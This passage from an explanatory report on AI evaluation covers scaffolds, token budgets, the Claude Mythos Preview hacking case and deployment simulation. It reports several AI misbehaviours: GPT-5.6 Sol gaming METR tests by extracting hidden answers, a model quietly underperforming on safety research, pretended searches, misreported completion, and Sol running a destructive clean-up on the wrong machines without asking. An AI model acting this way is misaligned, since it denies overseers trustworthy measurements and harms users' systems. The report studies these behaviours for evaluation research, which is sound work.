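OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so its customers had them all along. This gap therefore does not show that outsiders discovered a hidden ability. OpenAI knew how to run its model, but the evaluator's scaffold kept the model from retaining what it had learned. The standard score is still useful for comparing models. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model, trailed Astra by 15 points in the standard scaffold but by less than 2 in the adapted one, where both were close to the maximum.

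Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, reports an even larger gap. It says that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 in its scaffold, against an official 30.16% in ARC Prize's *Results*. The two scores may not be comparable, because official scores come from games that ARC Prize does not publish and Strands Agents may have used the public ones. Strands Agents is also advertising its own software. If both scores are for the same games, this is the best example so far of an outside group getting far more from a frontier model than its first test did.

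ARC Prize did verify an earlier result of this kind, on the previous version of the benchmark. A system that the outside firm Poetiq had built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at $30 a task, while the best commercial model on its own, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 (ARC Prize, 2025). Within a year GPT-6.2 Astra had passed Poetiq's system, scoring 95.8% at 50 cents a task.

### Larger token budgets

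A test can also miss an ability because it stops too early. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular looked for this in hacking tasks. Most evaluators had limited each attempt at such tasks to fairly few tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that models released since November 2025 could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

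A run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost around $3,500, which a developer, an evaluator or a determined user can afford. Earlier tests used low token limits mainly because older models soon got stuck and gained little from extra tokens.

In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported the effect in time horizons, meaning the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, this rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so AI also appears to improve faster when tested with a larger budget. Over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

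AISI's suggested explanation is that the number of tokens a model needs for a task grows roughly in line with the time a person needs, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, an AISI test that simulates an attack on a company's network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Hacking may be unusual in this respect. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one scaffold on five benchmarks from other fields. They compared the scores at the budget that evaluators typically allow with those at a much larger one:

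| Benchmark | Field | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | Software | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

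The gains in software are small partly because evaluators already allow these tasks millions of tokens. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. In medicine, 16,000 tokens were enough, and giving the models over 600 times as many made almost no difference. The result for mathematics is uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems.

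McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit up to 999 answers to each task and gave credit if any of them was correct. Counting the best answer instead of the first raised scores by 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, further answers added 25 points if the scaffold gave the model feedback on whether each one was right, but only 9 if it did not. A user who can run a program or check a proof has this kind of feedback. Someone asking for advice on an unusual illness usually does not, and would also have to recognize which of several answers was correct.

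### Why the results differ

The gaps between first and later results are usually widest when the first test used a poor set-up. Davidson and colleagues compared improved models with unimproved ones, ARC Prize's standard scaffold discarded the model's reasoning, and HAL's general scaffold forced every action through Python. METR started with scaffolds it had long used on similar tasks and found no further gains. A developer that tests a model in its own best scaffold avoids most of these gaps, but an outside evaluator with a generic scaffold may not, so these results favour developers over evaluators. The dispute over whether small models could have found the software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found also depends partly on what help each model got.

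METR also measured something different from Gundlach and colleagues. It gave its agents more tokens than they needed and counted successes. A scaffold that solved the same tasks for a hundredth of the price would have had the same time horizon, so METR could have found no difference even if Gundlach and colleagues are right about cost. Lower cost does not prove that a model has a new ability, but it affects who can afford to use one. This favours application builders, whose business is making a model do a particular job cheaply.

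Extra attempts and tokens help most where the model or its user can check the work, as in hacking, programming and mathematics. Tests with small budgets are therefore likely to miss the most in the fields where a missed ability could be most dangerous. This is a reason to use evaluators who specialise in those fields and can pay for long runs. Developers could do the same before release, but it was AISI and Irregular who showed that the usual limits were too low.

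None of these comparisons had a person working with the model, so they provide little evidence about the best argument for users, that an accountant or a doctor brings knowledge nobody has put into a test. The trials with doctors and GPT-4 suggest that this knowledge may or may not improve the results, depending on how the doctor and the model work together.

For well-defined software tasks, the evidence suggests that early testing is nearly sufficient, as long as the tester uses a competent scaffold and allows enough tokens. The ARC-AGI-3 scores show how badly a test can go wrong when the scaffold does not suit the model. Nobody has good enough measurements of what early tests miss to say whether they are nearly sufficient outside software, especially where people work alongside the model.

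### An experiment that could settle it

*MedicalHarness* (2026) describes a design that avoids the main weakness of the leaderboard data. Every model runs in every scaffold, several times, on the same tasks. The variation in scores then splits into a part due to the model, a part due to the scaffold, a part due to how well the two suit each other, and chance differences between runs. The scaffold's share is

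(SS_H + SS_MH) / SS_T,

where SS stands for a sum of squared differences, H for the scaffold (or harness), MH for the match between model and scaffold, and T for the total. Suppose that model A solves 70% of the tasks in either of two scaffolds, and model B solves 30% in one and 70% in the other. If chance plays no part, the model, the scaffold and the match each account for a third of the variation, so the scaffold's share is two thirds. A test of both models in B's better scaffold would have shown no difference between them.

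This design would show how much existing scaffolds matter. To learn how much outsiders can add after release, researchers would also need a record of what the developer could get the model to do at release. That day, the developer would give its best set-up and its scores to a neutral body, which would hold a secret set of tasks from software, medicine, accounting and other fields. Teams of application builders, evaluators and ordinary professionals would then have six months to improve on the developer's set-up, using only practice tasks. A team from the developer would also take part, to show how much of any gain comes from having more time.

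At the end, the neutral body would run every set-up on the secret tasks at several token budgets, with and without a person helping, and compare set-ups that cost the same. A gap of 5 percentage points between two set-ups would be statistically significant only with about 770 tasks, assuming that about half of the attempts succeed and the two sets of results are independent. METR's suite has 228 tasks, enough for a gap of about 9 points to be significant, though running both set-ups on the same tasks makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

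If the outside teams beat the developer's original set-up by only a few points, careful testing before release finds most of what a model can do on tasks like these. If they beat it by 20 points or more, and the developer's own team does not, finding out what a model can do on these tasks depends on outsiders.

Even this would cover only tasks that somebody had thought to include, so the teams should also be able to submit any new ability they find, along with a way to check it. The neutral body would test each one in the set-up the developer deposited, and ask the developer's staff for any dated record showing that they had already seen it.

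## A test case: the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was so good at hacking that only selected organisations would have access to it. Within months a government evaluator, several security companies and academic researchers had examined this ability. They disagreed in public, so readers can compare what each learned.

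A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could misuse, such as a missing check on incoming data. An exploit is a working way to misuse it, for instance to take control of the computer. An attacker needs both. Someone fixing the software only needs to know about the vulnerability, although a working exploit helps by proving that the flaw is real.

### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Over the six weeks before the announcement, they found out how well it could hack. They looked mainly for flaws that nobody knew about, because the model could not have memorised those. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple set-up. Staff put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, started the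 model in Claude Code and asked it, in effect, to find a security vulnerability. Each copy of the model focused on a different file, and the files that a model had rated most likely to contain a flaw came first. A final copy checked the reports.

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash other people's machines. The search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. In FreeBSD, a related system, the model found an old flaw and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider full control. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

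Carlini and colleagues considered exploits the bigger change. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, which is a 72% success rate based on the 250 attempts reported in the system card. According to the card, the test left out some of the browser's main protections, and nearly all the successes used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it used four flaws and Opus 4.6 used one. The new model was therefore far more reliable, but its roughly 90-fold lead in successes overstates the increase in the number of flaws it could exploit.

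Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and they attribute the ability to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. Outsiders cannot check the training record, but the explanation is plausible, because a model that can follow what a program actually does, rather than what its author intended, has much of what it needs to find flaws. Anthropic's staff expected a strong model but learned how well it could write exploits only by using it.

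Anthropic also had something to gain from the announcement. It sells access to its models, and a model too dangerous to release is good publicity. It launched the model with Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies and open-source projects use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in free use. Over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed in April, so it withheld the details and published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports instead. The fingerprints can later prove that a document existed in April, but not that its contents are correct. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the missing details a big problem. (He reportedly advises AISLE, one of the companies that disputed Anthropic's account.)

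### How Anthropic later measured exploits

Part of the difficulty in April was that Mythos Preview got nearly full marks on the existing tests. In May, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results on two harder benchmarks that academic researchers had built since then.

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with the fix for each, and automatically checks how far the model's exploit gets. Mythos Preview reached the highest level, where the exploit can run any code, on 21 of the 41. No other model reached that level in the benchmark's own scaffold, though one did so twice in a private scaffold. ExploitGym has 898 known flaws and a two-hour limit, and its standard test switches off some protections. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws in the intended way, and Opus 4.6 exploited 15.

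Anthropic supported the development of both benchmarks and ran its own models on them. These numbers are hard to inflate, however, because an exploit either works or does not, and ExploitBench checked the results and transcripts. Seunghyun Lee, a co-author, recognised a plan in one of the exploits that he and another expert had discussed privately and dismissed as too complex. But both benchmarks give the model the flaw, so they cannot show whether it would have found the flaw itself.

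In a third test, SCONE-bench, the model works in a simulation and has to both find and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain. Anthropic used 12 contracts whose flaws became public after the models' training data ended. With eight tries at each, Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12. This is better evidence that the model can find flaws unaided, but Anthropic helped design the benchmark, and a smart contract is tiny compared with an operating system.

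### What the UK institute confirmed

AISI sells neither AI models nor security software. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a small target system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The second kind, simulated attacks on whole networks, includes The Last Ones, which has 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed at Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial site, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI could not tell how well it would have handled the industrial equipment.

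AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks once somebody had given it access. AISI's simulations had no defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. But the model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so the scores may understate its ability.

AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as did the first version of Mythos Preview. With so few attempts, the difference between six successes and three could be chance, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

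These tests independently confirm that the model can carry out a long attack. But AISI built the targets with weaknesses in them, so the tests provide little evidence about whether the model can find unknown flaws in real software that experts have already spent years searching.

### Recognising a flaw and finding it

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, replied to Anthropic within two days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, gave eight small or cheap models the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, told them what the function did and where its data came from, and asked them to assess it. All eight recognised the flaw, but only one fully explained the much subtler OpenBSD flaw. Fort concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model, which is also a reason to buy AISLE's product.

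Fort said that this did not show small models finding the flaws by themselves or building exploits. A reader then pointed out that one of the models also reported a vulnerability in the corrected version of the FreeBSD code. Fort tested six models three times each on both versions. They recognised the real flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but reported a flaw that was no longer there in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected code. At that rate, a search through 1,000 ordinary functions with one real flaw would produce more than 600 false alarms. Ordinary code should cause fewer, because it looks less like the flawed version, but recognising a real flaw is weak evidence of ability if the model also reports that flaw in code that does not have it.

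AISLE's own record was better evidence. Its system had been searching real software for flaws since mid-2025, and by April outsiders had confirmed more than 180 of the flaws it found, including 15 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The system used models from several developers, including Anthropic, and no developer's models were consistently the best. So an application builder was finding unknown flaws with existing models months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

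Ten days after the announcement, Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reported tests of Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models, each run eight times, on the same two flaws. With less help, given only the whole file and a plain request to find the vulnerability, none of the models correctly explained either flaw, though some came close. Opus 4.6 usually mentioned the right FreeBSD function, but only after naming a different problem. The models did much better when Semgrep showed them only the function with the flaw. Semgrep concluded that conventional software should first pick out the suspicious places for the model, but it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells code-scanning software.

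In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), Isaac David and Arthur Gervais of University College London ran a similar test with six flaws that they linked to Mythos. They gave three models the right file, tools to search it and three attempts at each flaw. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1 and Kimi K2, an open-weight model, in none. In most attempts, the model reported some other plausible problem in the file. The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier it gives belongs to the much older Claude Opus 4, so the result probably understates what Anthropic's public models could do at the time.

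Fort had meanwhile tried whole files too. For *System Over Model*, he built a basic scanner that writes a short security briefing on each file, looks for common types of flaw and reviews every finding several times. With it, six models from OpenAI and Alibaba, most of them small, detected the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs and raised only one false alarm on the corrected version. Fort reported no such result for the OpenBSD flaw.

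| Test | What the models saw | FreeBSD flaw recognised | OpenBSD flaw fully explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | One function, with an explanation | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models |
| Semgrep, three leading models | One function | 24 of 24 runs | 1 of 24 runs |
| Semgrep, three leading models | The whole file | 2 of 24 runs | 0 of 24 runs |
| David and Gervais | The whole file, with search tools | 4 of 9 runs | 0 of 9 runs |
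| Fort, second test | The whole file, in his scanner | 13 of 18 runs | Not reported |

The testers scored answers differently, so only large differences in this table are meaningful. For the FreeBSD flaw, the set-up mattered at least as much as the model. Small models given the whole file in Fort's scanner did better than leading models given Semgrep's plain request. None of the testers in the table recovered the OpenBSD flaw from the whole file.

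Unlike Anthropic's staff, all these testers knew that the file contained a flaw. Fort therefore also ran his scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using one of OpenAI's cheapest models. It produced hundreds of candidates. He and his coding assistants examined only the 30 to 40 most promising and found several real bugs, one of which FreeBSD's maintainer had confirmed by the time Fort published. All of this work cost less than $100. Cheap models can thus find some unknown flaws without anyone pointing them to the right file, although Fort could not yet say how serious the new ones were.

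AISLE later tested cheap models on a larger scale. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, gave ten of them the files that contained 95 flaws AISLE's system had found. The best model rediscovered 65 in four passes. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript code but only 31% of those in C, the language of most operating systems. The benchmark also suits AISLE's methods, because it contains no flaw that AISLE's system had missed. In a separate experiment, reported in *Code-Augur* (2026), an agent running on the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro found a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that Mythos Preview had found first. Finding it took a little over two hours and cost $1.39, but this was only one flaw.

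A fair comparison would also need to include how often Mythos Preview missed the flaw. Anthropic spread its thousand OpenBSD runs across many files and did not report how many runs examined the right file but missed the flaw. Semgrep gave each model only eight tries, and a model that finds the flaw 30% of the time would still miss it on all eight in about 6% of cases. None of the outsiders in the table had access to Mythos Preview, so they could not run it in their own set-ups.

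### A better model or a bigger search

In June the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploits, into a single index in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had called the two models equal, partly because they compared GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to full marks on the older tests.

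Epoch AI found no good benchmark for discovering flaws, so it counted the ones that companies had published. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Project Glasswing included free model use, and OpenAI was paying for a similar programme, so people could have found many more flaws even with the old models if they searched much harder than before. Epoch AI judged the exploit result clear but the gain in finding flaws unclear.

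Mozilla, which makes Firefox, provides the closest thing to a comparison between models within one organisation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Anthropic does not say how much computation or staff time went into each search.

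The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, had the opposite experience. Mythos Preview's first scan found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had already searched curl's code, so there may have been little left to find. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no sign that the new model was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools.

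Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws may be that it can better tell real ones from false ones, by trying to write an exploit and seeing whether it works. Epoch AI considered this its most likely advantage, and the first checks supported that view. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 findings that the model had rated serious. They judged 90.6% real and 62.4% both real and serious.

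Later figures are less favorable. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* compared ratings in Anthropic's public ledger in September. Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings serious, while the software's maintainers gave that rating to 51.3% of the same findings. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic was reporting 37,966 findings by November, of which its ledger listed 217 as fixed, 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports that Stenberg had examined 34 new reports about curl and judged that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

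Patrick Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about vulnerabilities, so it too has a product to promote. The small number of fixes does not show that the other findings are false, since people have to check each one and Anthropic had published only about a fifth of them. The number of findings is still a poor measure of what Mythos Preview can do, because other Claude models had contributed to the total and Anthropic had also begun sending unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them.

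### Who discovered which part

Many models could already recognise a simple flaw when shown the right function. AISLE demonstrated this for the FreeBSD flaw, though the models' answers were useful only if something filtered out the false alarms.

Application builders and developers share the credit for discovering that AI can find unknown flaws without being told where they are. AISLE was using AI to find such flaws in 2025. Anthropic's staff did the same with Opus 4.6, and in April Carlini and colleagues told defenders that this older model had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. Mythos Preview was probably better, especially at finding subtle flaws like the one in OpenBSD, but nobody has shown how much better it is for the same money.

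Anthropic's staff discovered that a model could reliably turn flaws into exploits. Benchmark builders then created ways to measure that ability, and AISI independently showed that the model could also carry out a long attack. AISLE's experiments don't contradict this, because the small models it tested only described how they might exploit a flaw.

Ordinary users never had the chance to find the ability, so the exploit result does not show that they would have missed it. Anthropic engineers without security training got a working exploit overnight by asking for one, and curious users would surely have tried the same in the first days after a public release. Anthropic was first because it had the model first, and the discovery needed little else that only a developer has.

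An equal-budget trial could settle how much better Mythos Preview is than other systems at finding flaws. Researchers would choose a few dozen programs that no AI tool had searched and spend the same amount on each with Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and a scanner like Fort's running on cheap models. The programs' maintainers would judge the reports without knowing which system had written them, and the researchers would count real flaws, false alarms and the hours spent checking. They should repeat the trial at several budgets, because a cheap model that searches everywhere may win at $100 and lose at $20,000. Such a trial is now easier to arrange. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that since October, researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities can apply to use the newer Mythos 5.1. Researchers also need results on networks with active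 defenders, and AISI is building tests to provide them.

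## Whether tests still measure the strongest models

Tests of other abilities are becoming too easy for the strongest models, just as the older hacking tests were too easy for Mythos Preview. If tests can no longer show where these models fail, people will have to learn what the models can do by using them or watching others use them.

### Running out of hard tasks

METR estimates a model's time horizon by finding the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, so it needs tasks that the model often fails. By April 2026 it put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, compared with less than five times for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released about three months before Opus 4.6. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that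 Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence of the limit of its ability.

METR enlarged its task suite in January but had measured how long humans take on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. On 8 May it added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The larger suite had been able to measure the strongest models for a little over three months, and METR took another six months to publish a harder one.

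A test can also reach its limit while scores are well below full marks. HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, was just over a year old when OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) described it as close to its noise ceiling, the point at which better models stop getting clearly better scores. Adjusted for answer length, GPT-5 had scored 57.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0. On HealthBench Professional, a newer test based on clinicians' work, the score rose from 46.2 to 60.5. On the older test alone, OpenAI's models would have appeared to make no progress in medicine in almost a year.

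*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found that the five best models on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, were within 1.3 percentage points of each other. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so at a success rate of about 80%, chance alone can move a score by three or four points.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that METR's suite has run out of sufficiently hard tasks only for people who are satisfied with 50% success. He has a point. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos Preview's time horizon at 80% success as 4 hours, well within the range of METR's tasks. If its 50% time horizon is 16 hours, METR's curve implies 95% success only on tasks of up to about 50 minutes. That figure matters to a company deciding whether to let an agent handle its accounts unsupervised.

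Very high success rates are hard to measure, however, because a few faulty tasks can distort them. METR found seven faulty tasks among the 170 it used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and if those seven are impossible to pass, no model can score above 96%. Measuring reliability is also different from discovering new abilities, which requires tasks that a model has only just begun to complete. METR had too few of those.

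METR's data show how quickly models are improving more reliably than they show how capable any one model is, including the newest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time of models' time horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's estimates of human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ, each model's time horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

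### Models that break the rules of a task

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task forbade. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to obtain information about hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold.

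METR normally runs each task six times. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them. METR's usual rule is to score cheating as failure, but for Sol the result depended almost entirely on that choice:

| How METR scores the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
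| As successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

As a simplified example, suppose a model makes 30 attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It solves 10 honestly, fails 8 and cheats on 12. If k = 1 in METR's curve, the time horizon is 20 hours multiplied by the ratio of successes to failures. Scoring the cheating as failure gives 20 × 10/20 = 10 hours, excluding it gives 20 × 10/8 = 25 hours, and scoring it as success gives 20 × 22/8 = 55 hours. The fewer the honest failures, the more these estimates differ. A time horizon of 270 hours would mean 93% success on these tasks, so METR would have hardly any failures from which to estimate the limit of the model's ability.

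METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. The 270-hour figure counts cheating runs as successes, so it credits the model with work it may be unable to do. The 11.3-hour figure counts them as failures and may be too low, because the model might have been able to do some of that work without cheating. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. All three figures also depend on METR having caught the cheating. Any cheating run it missed counted as an honest success, so even 11.3 hours could be too high.

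Finding a way to read hidden tests takes skill, so the cheating showed something about Sol's abilities, though not what METR had set out to measure. Because its own test had failed, METR had to judge Sol partly by OpenAI's scores, even though independent evaluators exist partly so that the public doesn't have to rely on developers' own scores.

### Models that notice tests or hold back

METR (2026) warned in February that capable models may hold back in tests, and by then it had improved the automated monitors it uses to catch this. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research than on comparable capabilities research, without telling the people it was working for. In December the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of an Anthropic model considered the possibility that it was in an alignment test in nearly every case.

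Most tests are easy to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The model classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Tests were usually recognisable by their format, such as a request for a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests came from people who were trying it out or wanted help with schoolwork.

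A model that recognises a test does not necessarily do worse on it, and it can recognise one without saying so. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5. Sol may have been worse at noticing tests, or it may have stayed silent about more of the ones it noticed.

### Replaying real conversations

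OpenAI's main response is to make tests out of real use. In deployment simulation, a developer replays past conversations with a new model answering in place of the old one. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, describe five steps:

1. The developer takes a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest, including the old model's answer.
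2. The new model answers the message in a set-up that resembles the real product as closely as possible.
3. An automated audit searches the answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the instructions for the model that grades the answers, and counts how often each kind occurs. These rates are its forecasts for the release.
5. After the release, the developer grades real conversations with the new model in the same way and compares the results with its forecasts.

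The new model has little reason to suspect a test because real people wrote the messages. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 took 5.1% of the simulated conversations for tests, and almost the same share of real ones. Agents are harder to simulate because an unreleased model with access to live systems could do real damage. OpenAI therefore has a second model imitate the tools' responses, using the original conversation and a copy of the code as it was at the time.

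Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, its forecasts of 20 kinds of misbehaviour were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers can reduce.

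Their audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it, but they ran the audit only after the release. No one has tried the method on any other new misbehaviour, so it is unclear how many others it would catch.

### What the simulation found for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI simulated Sol's release in two settings. It first replayed ChatGPT conversations that people had had with GPT-5.5, Sol's predecessor, and forecast that Sol would break OpenAI's content rules about as often. Banned sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, while banned responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. Sol would also be about 30% less likely to misrepresent whether it had finished its work. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because OpenAI used a lenient statistical threshold at which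 about one in ten unchanged rates would appear to have changed.

OpenAI then replayed programming work by its own staff, with a less favourable result. Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. According to Transformer, this happened in about one task in 400. In one case from real internal use, a user had allowed Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking.

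Monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size, which supports the forecast. The simulation was also fairly realistic. When OpenAI showed Sol a real record and a simulated one and asked which was real, Sol chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a perfect simulation.

The same model therefore looked more honest about its work in chat and more reckless in programming. METR's tasks are mostly programming too, so a developer that replayed only chats could have missed the behavior that made METR's measurement useless.

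### Uses that are missing from old conversations

A replay covers only what people already asked the old model to do. If an accountant found that the old model misread her invoices, she probably stopped sending them, so the replay has no such message for the new model to answer. Even if she had kept sending them, Williams and colleagues left out conversations with file attachments, along with business accounts and the API that developers use to build applications. OpenAI acknowledges that people may use a more capable model differently. The long-running model whose failures OpenAI's staff noticed only in internal use may be an example, because few older conversations would have involved such long tasks.

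OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Something that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The new model usually gives just one answer in the simulation, so the method can't show what a user and a model might work out together over a long conversation.

So far OpenAI has used the method to look for misbehaviour, but it says the method could simulate any property of a model in use. A developer could, for example, replay requests that the old model failed and count how many the new one completes. This would measure progress on people's real problems, though somebody would still need to judge whether the answers were right.

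### Who holds the conversations

Users' main advantage is the variety of their problems, and deployment simulation gives the developer part of it. Users still supply the problems, but the developer sees how the new model handles them before any user does. An application builder can replay its customers' requests too, but usually only after it gets access to the new model.

Outside evaluators have much less usage data. Williams and colleagues tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave less, while guessing would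 be right half the time.

Evaluators usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Without it, the average error for misbehaviour such as deception rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, although that difference could be due to chance. Public chats are therefore good enough for a rough check of a chatbot. But WildChat's conversations date from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Williams and colleagues have not shown that a public collection would work for agents.

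### What METR has changed

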